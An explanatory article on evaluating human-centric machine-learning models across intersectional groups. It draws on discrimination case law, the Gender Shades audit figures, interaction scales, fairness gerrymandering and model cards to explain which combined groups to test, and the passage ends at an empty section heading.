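# Evaluating models that judge people by intersectional groups: which groups to test and why combinations matter

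## Intersectionality and the testing of models on groups of people

Intersectional evaluation checks how well a machine-learning model works for people who share two or more characteristics, such as Black women or men over 60 with dark skin, as well as for each characteristic on its own. It applies to human-centric models, whose inputs or decisions concern people. Examples include face recognisers, programs that screen job applications, and classifiers that estimate the chance of cancer from a photograph of a mole. The word "intersectional" comes from American legal scholarship of the late 1980s, where it described a gap in discrimination law. Machine-learning researchers adopted it about thirty years later because a model can do well on average for women and for Black people and still fail Black women.

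An attribute is one characteristic by which testers group people, such as gender, age, skin type or language. A combined group (or intersectional group) consists of people who share values on two or more attributes. A single-attribute audit reports results for men and women, then for Black and white people, but not for combinations of the two attributes. Disaggregated evaluation is the broader term for measuring performance separately for different groups instead of only overall, whether testers define those groups by one attribute or several.

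### Counting errors by group

A model that sorts people into "yes" and "no" can give a wrong "yes" or a wrong "no", so a single score is rarely enough to evaluate it. In an invented example, a classifier screens 1,000 people for skin cancer, 100 of whom have it.

| | Classifier flags cancer | Classifier gives the all-clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not have cancer | 45 | 855 | 900 |

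The false negative rate is the share of actual positives (here, people who have cancer) that the classifier misses. It misses 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives (people who do not have cancer) that it wrongly flags. It flags 45 out of 900, or 5%. Overall accuracy is 93.5%, which makes the errors look less serious than they are, because most of the people screened are healthy and the classifier gets most of them right. Which error matters more depends on the use. In cancer screening, a false negative can lead to a death, while a false positive usually leads to a biopsy. In a police search for a suspect's face, a false positive can send officers to the wrong person's home.

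Disaggregated evaluation repeats this table for each group. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people are Black women over 60, five of them have cancer, and the classifier misses four. Their false negative rate is 80%, compared with about 17% (16 out of 95) for everyone else. The overall rate is still 20%, so the table above doesn't show this gap. Separate tables for women, Black patients and people over 60 would still partly hide it, because each would mix the four missed cases with those of people for whom the classifier works.

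Judges faced a version of this difficulty long before engineers did.

### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race or sex, among other grounds. In the mid-1970s five Black women used it to sue General Motors over layoffs at its assembly plant in St Louis. The company had laid off workers by seniority, under a "last hired-first fired" rule in its labour agreement. The rule mentioned neither race nor sex, but the plaintiffs argued that it prolonged the effects of past exclusion. If a company keeps a group out for years and then starts hiring from it, the members of that group will be its newest employees and the first to be laid off under such a rule.

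General Motors' employment record gave this claim some support. Legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) recounts that the company hired no Black women before 1964 and, in a later recession, laid off every Black woman it had hired after 1970. The five women therefore sued on behalf of Black women specifically, rather than all women or all Black workers.

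In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri refused to hear a claim that combined race and sex discrimination. Judge Harris Kenneth Wangelin noted that the plaintiffs had cited no decision treating Black women as a special protected class, and that the court had found none in its own research. He reasoned that letting them combine two remedies would create a "super-remedy" beyond what the drafters of the statutes had intended. The women could argue race discrimination, sex discrimination, or either in the alternative, "but not a combination of both".

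Wangelin then considered the sex and race claims separately. The court gave General Motors judgment on the sex claim without a trial, reasoning mainly that the company had hired women for a number of years before the 1964 Act, so the seniority system could not be perpetuating a past exclusion of women. The court also relied on a Missouri law that restricted women's employment and on a 1973 agreement between the company and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) about hiring women. It found that the plaintiffs had stated a claim of race discrimination, but dismissed that claim "without prejudice", which left them free to bring it again, and suggested that they join *Mosley v. General Motors*, a race discrimination suit already pending against the same company.

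The injury in this case was the layoffs, and hiring was the past wrong. Short retellings, including some in the machine-learning literature, instead describe a hiring case in which the company had two defences: it employed women (white ones, in the offices) and Black people (men, on the factory floor), so it had discriminated against nobody. Only the first defence matches the opinion. Wangelin did treat the hiring of women as a defence to the sex claim, and those women, as Crenshaw points out, were white. But he did not hold that the presence of Black men defeated the race claim. He sent that claim elsewhere to save the courts' time, although the plaintiffs' lawyers objected that theirs was not purely a race case. The *Mosley* plaintiffs later won part of their suit, but the court in that case never considered the seniority system.

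In 1977 the federal appeals court also rejected the seniority challenge, but for a different reason. The Supreme Court had just ruled, in *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States*, that Title VII protects a neutral seniority system even if it prolongs the effects of discrimination from before the Act. On that reasoning, recognising Black women as a class would probably not have saved their challenge to the layoffs. The case matters more for how the trial court reasoned about groups than for who won.

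Wangelin also feared new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination", which the court saw as a Pandora's box. Combinations do multiply quickly, but this was a weak reason to turn these plaintiffs away, because they had asked the court to recognize one group, with a documented history at one employer. Crenshaw adds that courts did not apply the worry evenly. A white man who alleges "reverse discrimination" also brings a combined claim. If he had to prove race and sex discrimination separately, he would fail on race, because the employer does not discriminate against white women, and on sex, because it does not discriminate against Black men. Crenshaw found no court that had turned a white man away on this ground.

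### Why two separate tests can miss the harm

Crenshaw's article introduced the term "intersectionality", but *Intersectionality and Title VII* (Mayeri, 2015) traces the idea to before the Civil Rights Act passed. In April 1964, when the ban on sex discrimination was in danger in the Senate, the lawyer Pauli Murray circulated a memorandum arguing that a ban on race discrimination alone would leave Black women exposed. A Black woman, Murray wrote, could hardly tell whether an employer had turned her away for her race or for her sex.

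Crenshaw also explained why courts kept missing this. They asked whether a person would have fared better "but for" her sex, or "but for" her race. This question suits someone with a single disadvantage. White women and Black men can each be compared with white men, and in each case one attribute explains the gap. Over time, Crenshaw argues, white women's experience came to define sex discrimination, and Black men's came to define race discrimination. Black women were then protected only where their treatment resembled that of one of these groups. An employer that hires white women and Black men but no Black women can pass a test for sex, because it hires women, and a test for race, because it hires Black people, but neither test checks whether it hires Black women.

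Testing for discrimination against Black women separately can also go wrong, as a second case in the article, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, shows. Moore, a Black woman, alleged that her employer discriminated by race and sex in promotions. Between 1976 and 1979, white men held 70 to 77% of the first-level supervisory posts, Black men 9 to 11%, white women 2 to 3%, and Black women 0 to 2.2%. Black women held no posts in the top five labour grades. The appeals court would not let Moore represent women in general because she had complained of discrimination only as a Black woman, so she could not rely on the figures for all women. It then narrowed the relevant pool to Black women it considered qualified. That pool was so small that two more promotions would have brought the number of Black women supervisors up to the expected level, and the court found no adequate evidence of discrimination.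 Moore had identified the right group, but it contained too few people to prove anything, a problem that also arises when models are tested on combined groups.

In a third case, *Payne v. Travenol*, the trial court found extensive race discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant and awarded back pay to Black women only. It had decided that Black women could not represent Black men, whose interests might conflict with theirs.

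Crenshaw concedes that these complaints can look inconsistent, because the court in *DeGraffenreid* treated Black women as too similar to other women, while the courts in the other two cases treated them as too different. She answers with an analogy to traffic. Cars enter a crossroads from every direction, and an accident there may involve one car or several. Similarly, a Black woman may suffer the same discrimination as white women, the same as Black men, or both at once. Sometimes, Crenshaw writes, Black women experience discrimination "as Black women", which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination".

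That last step carries most of the theoretical weight, and there are two ways to take it. One concerns size. Suppose a face recogniser fails on 4% of white men, 7% of white women and 8% of Black men. Being a woman seems to add three points and being Black four, so simple addition predicts 11% for Black women. If the measured rate is 18%, the remaining seven points are what statisticians call an interaction: the part of the combined group's error rate that the separate effects do not predict. (At exactly 11% there would be no interaction, and Black women would still have the worst rate of the four groups.)

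The other concerns kind, and here arithmetic is less help. Much feminist writing of the time, Crenshaw observes, attacked the stereotype of women as passive and dependent. But American society did not see Black women as passive, and it did not see Black men as powerful. A study that looked for the passive stereotype and found little of it among descriptions of Black women might report good news, when the truth was that Black women faced a different stereotype which the study had not thought to measure. No adding up of race effects and sex effects will recover a harm that nobody wrote down as a category.​

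The kind of harm an intersectional group faces seems to deserve more attention than the size of the harm. A tester can compute an interaction from any table that has the right columns, but a different kind of harm may need a new column to record it.

### Three readings of one idea

Later writers have used "intersectionality" for at least three different claims, and all of them have some footing in the 1989 article.

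Intersectionality, as a claim about experience, holds that being a Black woman is not the sum of being Black and being a woman, and that people who belong to such a combination of groups know things about that experience that others do not. The natural evidence is testimony, so someone examining a hiring screen this way would start by asking Black women who had applied for jobs through it what happened to them.

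Intersectionality, as a claim about social structures, concerns institutions more than individuals. The best-known form of this claim is the "matrix of domination", which the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described in *Black Feminist Thought*. The term refers to the overall organisation of power in a society, within which racism, sexism and class inequality arise and support one another. Collins's examples include the concentration of Black American women in domestic work, which combined with segregated housing and schooling to produce a shared situation that none of these arrangements would have produced alone. The same person can have an advantage on one attribute and a disadvantage on another. Crenshaw describes a basement in which disadvantaged people stand on one another's shoulders, with those who have a single disadvantage at the top, near a hatch to the floor above. The law lets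 through people who can say that only the ceiling holds them back, while those lower down, who have more disadvantages, mostly stay where they are. On this reading, someone examining the hiring screen would ask who held the jobs before, who chose the past decisions the model learned from, and who profits from it.

The third reading is a rule for handling data, which is to cross-tabulate the attributes and look at every cell as well as the totals for each attribute. Moore's promotion figures, split by race and sex together, are an early example. The rule is easy to state and check, and it requires no theory of power. It would apply equally well to handedness and hair colour. This neutrality makes it attractive to engineers, but it also means that the three readings can lead to different conclusions. A face recogniser could satisfy the rule by having identical error rates in every cell, while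 the police used it almost entirely in poor Black neighbourhoods, where its few errors would then fall. Whether cross-tabulation should be called intersectionality is still in dispute.

Sociologists debated the use of categories before machine learning researchers did. McCall (2005), in *The Complexity of Intersectionality*, sorted existing research by how it treats them. Anticategorical work takes apart categories such as race and gender, on the view that social life is too fluid for them and that drawing boundaries between groups helps produce inequality. Intracategorical work studies a particular group at a neglected intersection to show the complexity of life within it, while remaining critical of the categories. McCall credits this approach with starting the field, and Crenshaw's focus on Black women fits it well. Intercategorical work provisionally uses existing categories to document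 inequality among many groups at once.

Disaggregated evaluation is closest to the intercategorical approach. A tester accepts an imperfect list of genders, ages and skin types because there is nothing to count without one. The anticategorical objection still applies whenever someone has to decide which category a face in a photograph belongs to. When McCall wrote, the intercategorical approach was "neither widely known nor widely used", and she made introducing it a main purpose of her article.

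Intersectionality reached a much larger audience through machine learning. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* reported the errors of commercial face-analysis products for combinations of gender and skin type. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents released with a model that have space for results on single attributes and on combinations of them. According to Mayeri, most American courts had already stopped rejecting claims of discrimination on combined grounds out of hand by the mid-1990s.

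When the researchers adopted cross-tabulation, they inherited the problem that had troubled Judge Wangelin, which is that combining categories produces many groups. Two genders, five age bands, six skin types and four languages make 240 combined groups. Few test sets contain enough people in every group, so someone has to decide which groups to examine.

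## How results for one attribute hide errors on combined groups

An error rate for women is an average over different subgroups of women, so it can hide which subgroups have the most errors. How much it hides depends on the sizes of the subgroups and on how the errors are distributed among them.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the standard example. It tested three products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The tests date from April and May 2017, and the companies have since replaced or withdrawn the products. The study is still useful because it gives the error rate and size of each combined group, so anyone can redo the arithmetic.

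### The Gender Shades test

Gender classification differs from face recognition, which matches a face to an identity. Buolamwini and Gebru needed photographs of enough people in each combined group to test gender classification, and existing test sets did not have enough. In IJB-A, a set released by the US standards agency NIST, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and 4.4% were women with darker skin.

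They therefore built a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments ranked high for gender balance, and the African and Nordic populations are towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Three annotators, including the authors, labelled each person's gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin into six types. They grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker", partly to reduce the effect of labels that were off by one type. The annotators judged gender from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. They used only two genders because the products offered only two.

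The share of people each product misclassified was as follows.

| Group | Share of test set | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| All women | 44.6% | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All men | 55.4% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
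| All darker | 46.4% | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| All lighter | 53.6% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Image quality could have produced some of this pattern. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, and nearly all the darker-skinned people in the set sat in African parliaments. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at South Africa, where one parliament photographed 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned members in much the same way. The error rates for darker-skinned women there were 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. Microsoft's product made no errors on the other South African groups.

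Only about 27 of those South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so their error rate of zero is an imprecise estimate. But the contrast with darker women is far too large to be due to chance, and the check makes image quality an unlikely explanation for most of the gap. The check does not show that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may occur with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

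### A weighted average

Microsoft's overall error rate follows from the four combined groups. Multiply each group's error rate by its share of the test set, and add:

0.213 × 20.8% + 0.250 × 6.0% + 0.233 × 1.7% + 0.303 × 0.0% = 6.3%

Darker-skinned women contribute 4.4 of the 6.3 percentage points of error. They were about a fifth of the people tested but accounted for about 70% of the errors. IBM's four group error rates combine in the same way to give its overall rate of 12.1%, but Face++'s published rates do not exactly reproduce its total.

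Single-attribute results work the same way, with shares taken inside the group. Darker women were about 48% of the women and lighter women about 52%, so Microsoft's error rate for women is 0.48 × 20.8% plus 0.52 × 1.7%, or about 10.8%. (The published figure is 10.7%, and rounding accounts for the difference.) The general rule for attributes A and B is:

error rate for a = sum, over every value b, of (share of b among people with a) × (error rate for people with both a and b)

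For a false negative rate, the shares count only actual positives, and for a false positive rate only actual negatives.

The sum also clears up a labelling problem in the paper, which gives its error rate as "1-PPV". PPV, or positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled female who really are female. In a group of only darker women, nobody labelled female is wrongly labelled, so 1-PPV would be zero. The published rates match the overall rate when weighted by group size, so they are the share of each group that the product misclassified. The paper probably swapped two labels, because it describes its "true positive rate" as how often a prediction of female is correct, which is the PPV.

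The average weights each group by its share of the test set, so it changes with the mix of people even if the model does not. Suppose Microsoft's product had kept its error rate for each group when tested on IJB-A, where lighter men were 59.4% of the people. Its overall error rate would have been 2.2% instead of 6.3%. The rate for darker-skinned people would also have fallen, from 12.9% to 9.2%, because most of the darker-skinned people in IJB-A were men. The rate for darker women would not have changed.

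The error rate for a single-attribute group, such as women, is a weighted average of the rates for the combined groups within it, so it lies between the lowest and highest of those rates. The worst-served combined group therefore does at least as badly as the worst single-attribute result, and usually worse. If every combined group has the same error rate, so do women and men, and so do people with darker and lighter skin. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) proves a version of this for "differential fairness", a limit on how far a model's outcomes may differ between any two combined groups. A model that stays within the limit for groups defined by gender, race and nationality together also stays within it for each of those attributes and each pair, but meeting the limit for each attribute and pair does not guarantee meeting it for all three together.

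An accurate error rate for one attribute can still be misleading. Face++ had an error rate of 16.5% for darker-skinned people and 4.7% for lighter-skinned people, but skin type made no visible difference among men. The rate was 0.7% for darker men (roughly two errors in 318) and 0.8% for lighter men (roughly three in 385). Men were 54% of the darker-skinned people in the test, so the 16.5% rate greatly overstated the errors for most of that group. An engineer who saw only the skin-type results might have collected more photographs of darker-skinned people in general, when the product needed to improve on darker-skinned women.

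### Measuring the interaction

Darker women had higher error rates than the separate effects of gender and skin color would predict. Microsoft's error rate was 0.0% for lighter men, 1.7% for lighter women and 6.0% for darker men. If the two effects simply added up, the rate for darker women would be 7.7%, but the measured rate was 20.8%. The 13.1-point difference, called the interaction, makes up nearly two thirds of the group's error rate. The same calculation gives 18.8% for IBM, where the measured rate was 34.7%, and 5.9% for Face++, where it was 34.5%.

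Not all studies measure effects from the same baseline. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) use the average of the whole population. In the simplest form of their calculation, the interaction is the combined group's rate, minus the rate for each of its two attributes, plus the overall rate. For Microsoft's darker women, that is 20.8 − 10.7 − 12.9 + 6.3 = 3.5 points.

The figures 13.1 and 3.5 describe the same classifier and differ only because they use different baselines. The averages for women and for darker-skinned people already contain the errors on darker-skinned women, so a forecast built from those averages includes much of the interaction it is meant to reveal. With two attributes of two values each, and equal numbers in all four groups, the smaller figure is always exactly a quarter of the larger. Interactions reported by two audits are comparable only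 if both audits use the same baseline.

Many audits do not compare a combined group's result with an additive prediction. They report an intersectional effect whenever the group does worse than each of its attributes would suggest alone. A group can meet that test when the separate effects of its attributes add up, without any interaction between them. In the earlier face recogniser example, Black women with exactly the predicted error rate of 11% would still do worse than white women at 7% and Black men at 8%.

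Rahul and colleagues measured how often the common test finds interactions that don't exist. They built 150 artificial datasets from language models' ratings of fictional people, keeping the effect of each attribute but removing every interaction. Each dataset had 738 combined groups. With a standard check for statistical significance, the common test falsely flagged an average of 66.1 groups per dataset. A test that compared each group with an additive forecast, which sums the attributes' separate effects, falsely flagged an average of 0.09. The common test can still identify a group that does badly, but it is poor evidence that the attributes interact.

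Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, fit a regression to each group's error rates, measured on real people, and test how well simpler versions fit. If a version without interaction terms fits about as well, there is little evidence that combining attributes affects error rates beyond the sum of their separate effects.

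### Adding or multiplying

Addition is not the only way to combine two effects. Statisticians often work with odds, the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error, and assume that effects multiply. (Microsoft's results cannot go through this calculation, because its error rate for lighter men was zero and the calculation would divide by it.)

For IBM, the odds of an error were about 0.003 for lighter men and 0.136 for darker men, so darker skin multiplied the odds among men by about 45. The odds for lighter women were 0.076. If darker skin had multiplied those by 45 as well, the odds for darker women would have been about 3.5, an error rate of 78%. The measured rate was 34.7%, which is much lower than this forecast but 15.9 points higher than the additive one. The same four error rates therefore give a negative interaction on the odds scale and a positive interaction on the additive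 scale.

The exact size of the odds forecast is unreliable. An error rate of 0.3% for lighter men is about one man in 385, and one more error would have cut the factor of 45 to about 26. The negative sign is more reliable, since it would not change with up to seven errors in that group.

This applies beyond IBM's figures. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that whether an interaction is present, and how large it is, depends on the scale, and that if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one scale. To see why, suppose the error rate is p for lighter men, p + a for lighter women and p + b for darker men. Adding the effects gives a forecast of p + a + b for darker women. Multiplying them as ratios gives (p + a)(p + b)/p, which equals p + a + b + ab/p. The two forecasts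 differ by ab/p, which is zero only if one of the attributes makes no difference. When both matter, no result can match both forecasts, so a claim that "there is no interaction" is incomplete without a scale.

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) reviews the arguments for each scale. The additive scale helps someone deciding whether to use a model because it shows how many people are affected. An interaction of 15.9 points means 159 more errors for every 1,000 darker women than the separate effects predict. Working with odds never predicts an impossible error rate, whereas multiplying IBM's plain error rates would predict that the product misclassifies 284% of darker women.

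The same group is worst served whether we compare error rates or odds, because the odds rise whenever the error rate rises. For IBM, that group is darker women. The choice of scale changes only the forecast, which, unlike the measured rate, depends on an assumption about how effects combine.

An interaction isn't necessary for serious harm either. *Understanding unequal ageing*, which deals with health inequalities, describes additive effects as one disadvantage layered on another, and cites emerging research in which these effects account for most of the often large differences between combined groups. It also argues that the absence of an interaction doesn't disprove intersectionality. For a tester, measuring a combined group's error rate seems more urgent than measuring the interaction. The interaction can then help identify the cause, because a large one suggests that fixing the model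 for women in general and for darker-skinned people in general may not be enough.

### Passing both tests and failing every group

In the Microsoft results, the single-attribute figures at least showed that there was a problem, since results were worse for women than for men and worse for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people. But single-attribute figures can also show no disparity at all. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, in which a classifier gives a positive answer only to Black men and white women, and to all of them. If a positive answer means a job interview and each group has 100 applicants, the invitations look like this.

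| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| White applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An audit by gender or race alone finds no difference, even though invitation rates for the combined groups differ as much as possible. Comparing error rates instead would not reveal the difference either. If half of each combined group is qualified, the classifier turns away every qualified Black woman and every qualified white man, but the false negative rate is 50% for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants.

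In this example, being a woman eliminates a Black applicant's chance of success and guarantees a white applicant's. VanderWeele and Knol call such reversals "qualitative" or "crossover" interactions. Unlike IBM's interaction, a reversal keeps its sign after a switch from percentages to odds, because the switch preserves the order of the groups.

Kearns and colleagues call this problem "fairness gerrymandering" and say it can be deliberate or accidental. A developer told to close the gender gap and the race gap could meet both targets by favouring Black men and white women. Their example is extreme, but they found similar violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real datasets. They also developed an algorithm to search for the affected groups.

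*Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026), which uses government data, reports that tests of one attribute at a time found a remarkably small error gap for people in a category labelled "Africa". The researchers then held one attribute fixed, measured how much the errors varied with a second one, such as religion, and averaged the results. On this measure, the same people had the highest error rates of any combined group. The two measures differ, so the contrast is less clean than in the interview example, but it suggests a similar danger. A group can look typical as a whole while the model treats its members very differently from one another. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) notes that recent bias audits still mostly ignore combined groups.

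### When single-attribute results are enough

Single-attribute results and the size of each combined group are sometimes enough to estimate a combined group's error rate closely. The Microsoft test included 567 women, with an error rate of 10.7%, or about 61 errors. It also included 681 lighter-skinned people, with an error rate of 0.7%, or about five errors. So at most five of the women's errors were on lighter-skinned women, and at least 56 were on the 271 darker-skinned women. That puts the error rate for darker-skinned women between about 21% and 22%, which agrees with the measured rate of 20.8% after allowing for rounding.

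This works because the product made almost no errors on lighter-skinned people, so nearly all of its errors on women must have been on darker-skinned women. The same reasoning doesn't help in the interview example, where the single-attribute results are compatible with any invitation rate for Black women from 0% to 100%.

If all four groups in a test set are the same size, the gap between darker women and lighter men also equals the gender gap plus the skin-type gap, however the two attributes interact. For Microsoft, those gaps were 8.1 and 12.2 points, which add up to 20.3, close to the measured 20.8 because the groups were nearly equal in size. But this sum gives only the difference between the two groups. In the interview example, it correctly predicts no gap between Black women and white men but doesn't show that neither group got any interviews.

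Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, identify conditions under which the largest gap between combined groups can be calculated exactly from single-attribute results. The attributes must be independent in the population, so that, for instance, women are as common among Black people as among white people. They must also be independent among people who receive the same answer from the model. If each gap is measured as the logarithm of a ratio between rates, the largest gap between combined groups is then a sum of single-attribute gaps.

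Kearns and colleagues' example meets the population condition, since half of each race is female. It fails the condition on the model's answers because only white women and Black men get interviews. Molina and Loiseau say their conditions are too strong to expect in practice.

For a yes-or-no model, the conditions for the exact result are stricter than they look. They require the rates of "yes" to combine by multiplication, and the rates of "no" as well. Since the two rates add up to 100% in every group, the rates of "yes" must also combine by addition. As the algebra for IBM showed, rates can combine in both ways only if one attribute makes no difference. With two attributes, then, the exact result covers only models whose answers depend on at most one of them. A tester could reasonably report results for a single attribute for such a model, but would usually have to look at the combined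 groups first to know that this was the case.

### What the companies fixed

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies' products on the same portraits in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. Error rates had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker women, more than for any other group, and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. Much of the overall improvement came from darker women. They were 21.3% of the people in the portraits, so a fall of 30.4 points in their error rate lowers the overall rate by about 6.5 points.

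The new audit also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Their error rates for darker women were 31.4% and 22.5%. These rates are consistent with public exposure having pushed the named companies to act, but they don't prove it, because nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's progress over the same period.

The improvements did not extend to every task. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (*Saving Face*, 2020) tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on CelebSET, a set of photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. For each task, they compared accuracy on the best-served and worst-served combined groups.

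| Gap between best and worst group | Gender classification | Age classification |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.47 points |
| Amazon | 0.50 points | 29.10 points |
| Clarifai | 19.10 points | 11.21 points |

Earlier audits had publicly tested Microsoft and Amazon on gender classification, and both companies had nearly closed the gap on that task. On age, both still did far worse on darker women than on the best-served group, even though an answer up to eight years off counted as correct. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, had a gap in gender classification similar to those of 2017.

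The age figures are rough, because 20 photographs of one celebrity are weaker evidence than photographs of 20 different people, and because the researchers estimated each age from the date of birth and the photograph's upload date. Even so, gaps of 29 points alongside gaps of half a point or less suggest that the companies had fixed only the task under scrutiny. Raji and colleagues also question whether gender classification was worth fixing, because software that sorts everyone into two genders excludes non-binary people and can harm transgender people even when its error rates are equal.

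Two of the companies eventually gave up classifying gender from faces. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, IBM no longer makes face recognition or face analysis software, and Microsoft announced that it would retire its gender classifier in 2023, along with its estimates of age and emotion.

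## Choosing groups from the intended use and the place of deployment

The audits of face-analysis products suggest that developers fix the problems someone has measured, so the choice of groups matters. Evaluators also have to choose groups anew for each kind of model. Skin type can affect a program that analyzes photographs of moles, but it has no obvious effect on one that processes typed job applications, where a foreign name or a gap in employment could matter more.

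### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) tied the choice of groups to a model's intended use in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card gives results for single and combined groups, along with what the model is for, who should use it and which uses are out of scope.

The "factors" used to break down the results include groups of people, instruments and environments. Instruments include the camera or microphone and its settings. Environments include lighting and humidity, both of which can affect face detection. Factors can also combine. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin. A test in a bright studio could therefore miss a gap between skin types that appears when people use the same product in a dim corridor.

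A model card lists the factors that could foreseeably change how well the model works (relevant factors) separately from those the developer tested (evaluation factors). If the two differ, the developer should explain why, so that a buyer can see which groups went untested. Mitchell and colleagues expected such differences. For example, skin type is relevant to face detection, but they thought test sets labelled by skin type might stay scarce until reporting by group became standard.

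"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards, one of them for a smile detector. Its intended uses include finding smiling photographs, adding cartoon smiles to pictures and describing images to blind people. The card lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as relevant factors. The researchers tested only gender and age, because the public set of celebrity photographs they used had no labels for the others. The age labels were crude, since annotators had sorted people into "young" and "old" by appearance.

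The detector's false discovery rate, the share of its "smiling" labels that were wrong, was much higher for older men than for the other groups. A wrong label matters little in an app that collects cheerful holiday pictures, but it matters more if a blind person relies on the detector to tell whether an older man is joking.

The false discovery rate also depends on how many people in a group smile. Suppose a detector catches 90% of smiles and wrongly labels 5% of unsmiling faces in every group. About 5% of its "smiling" labels will be wrong for a group that smiles in half of its photographs, and about 14% for a group that smiles in a quarter of them. Older men might therefore have had the highest false discovery rate partly because fewer of them smile for photographs. The card also includes the false positive rate, which does not depend on how common smiles are, and a tester would want to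 compare the two rates before concluding that the detector works worse for older men.

The other sample card covers a classifier from Jigsaw, a Google unit, that scores how likely readers are to find an online comment toxic. The groups tested are the people mentioned in comments, rather than those who write or moderate them. The testers put terms for frequently attacked groups, defined by sexual orientation, gender identity and race, into template sentences. They used invented sentences because real comments about these groups are disproportionately abusive, and a fair test also needs harmless ones. The first version of the classifier did badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", and the fifth performed much more evenly across terms.

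This test addresses the concern that a moderation tool might treat any mention of gay people as abuse. It cannot show whether the tool misjudges people who write in a particular dialect, because the templates change who is mentioned but not the dialect.

### From the use to the groups

A model card should explain how developers determined the relevant factors, but the format doesn't specify a method. The published advice can be combined into a seven-step procedure.

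1. State the use and its foreseeable misuses. The smile detector's card rules out emotion detection, but a shop might still use the detector to score how friendly its staff look. People whose faces move little because of Parkinson's disease would then belong on the list of groups.

2. List everyone the model affects, including people who never use it. Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, exposed in 2019, as an example of algorithms harming marginalised people. The parents whom the authorities wrongly accused of fraud were not the software's users.

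3. Ask which error harms whom. In Mitchell and colleagues' example of surveillance, the operators may want few missed detections, while the people under surveillance may want few false ones.

4. Ask by what route each attribute could change the input, the label or the consequence. The input is what the model receives, such as a photograph. The label is the answer that developers treat as correct, and it can be wrong more often for some groups. The consequence is what happens after the model's answer: a frozen bank payment hurts someone without savings more than someone with them.

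5. Add groups with a history of mistreatment in that setting, even if no route is obvious. Barocas and colleagues give the reason that poor performance for these groups may compound existing injustices.

6. Cross the attributes that share a route. A strong accent and a cheap microphone both affect the sound that a speech recogniser receives, so people with both may have especially high error rates.

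7. Record what was left out and why. The reason might be missing labels, too few people, a legal restriction or the lack of a plausible route.

Thinking about how an attribute could affect a model's accuracy can reveal attributes that a standard list would miss. Income, for example, can matter even for software that names household objects. Barocas and colleagues describe a study in which DeVries and colleagues tested six such products on photographs from fifty countries. All six were substantially less accurate on images from poorer countries and households.

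Grouping attributes by route also reduces the number of combinations to test. Eight attributes make 28 pairs. If four affect only the input and the other four affect only the consequence, pairing attributes within each route leaves 12. The 16 omitted pairs matter less for measuring errors, because an attribute that affects only the consequence should not change the error rate. They still matter for judging harm. If a speech recogniser often fails people with a certain accent, and some of them need it to call an ambulance, those people are worst off even if their error rate is no higher than that of others with the accent.

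The weakness of this shortcut is that it relies on the tester's guesses about how the model goes wrong. A broad first test can check some of those guesses.

### Breadth against certainty

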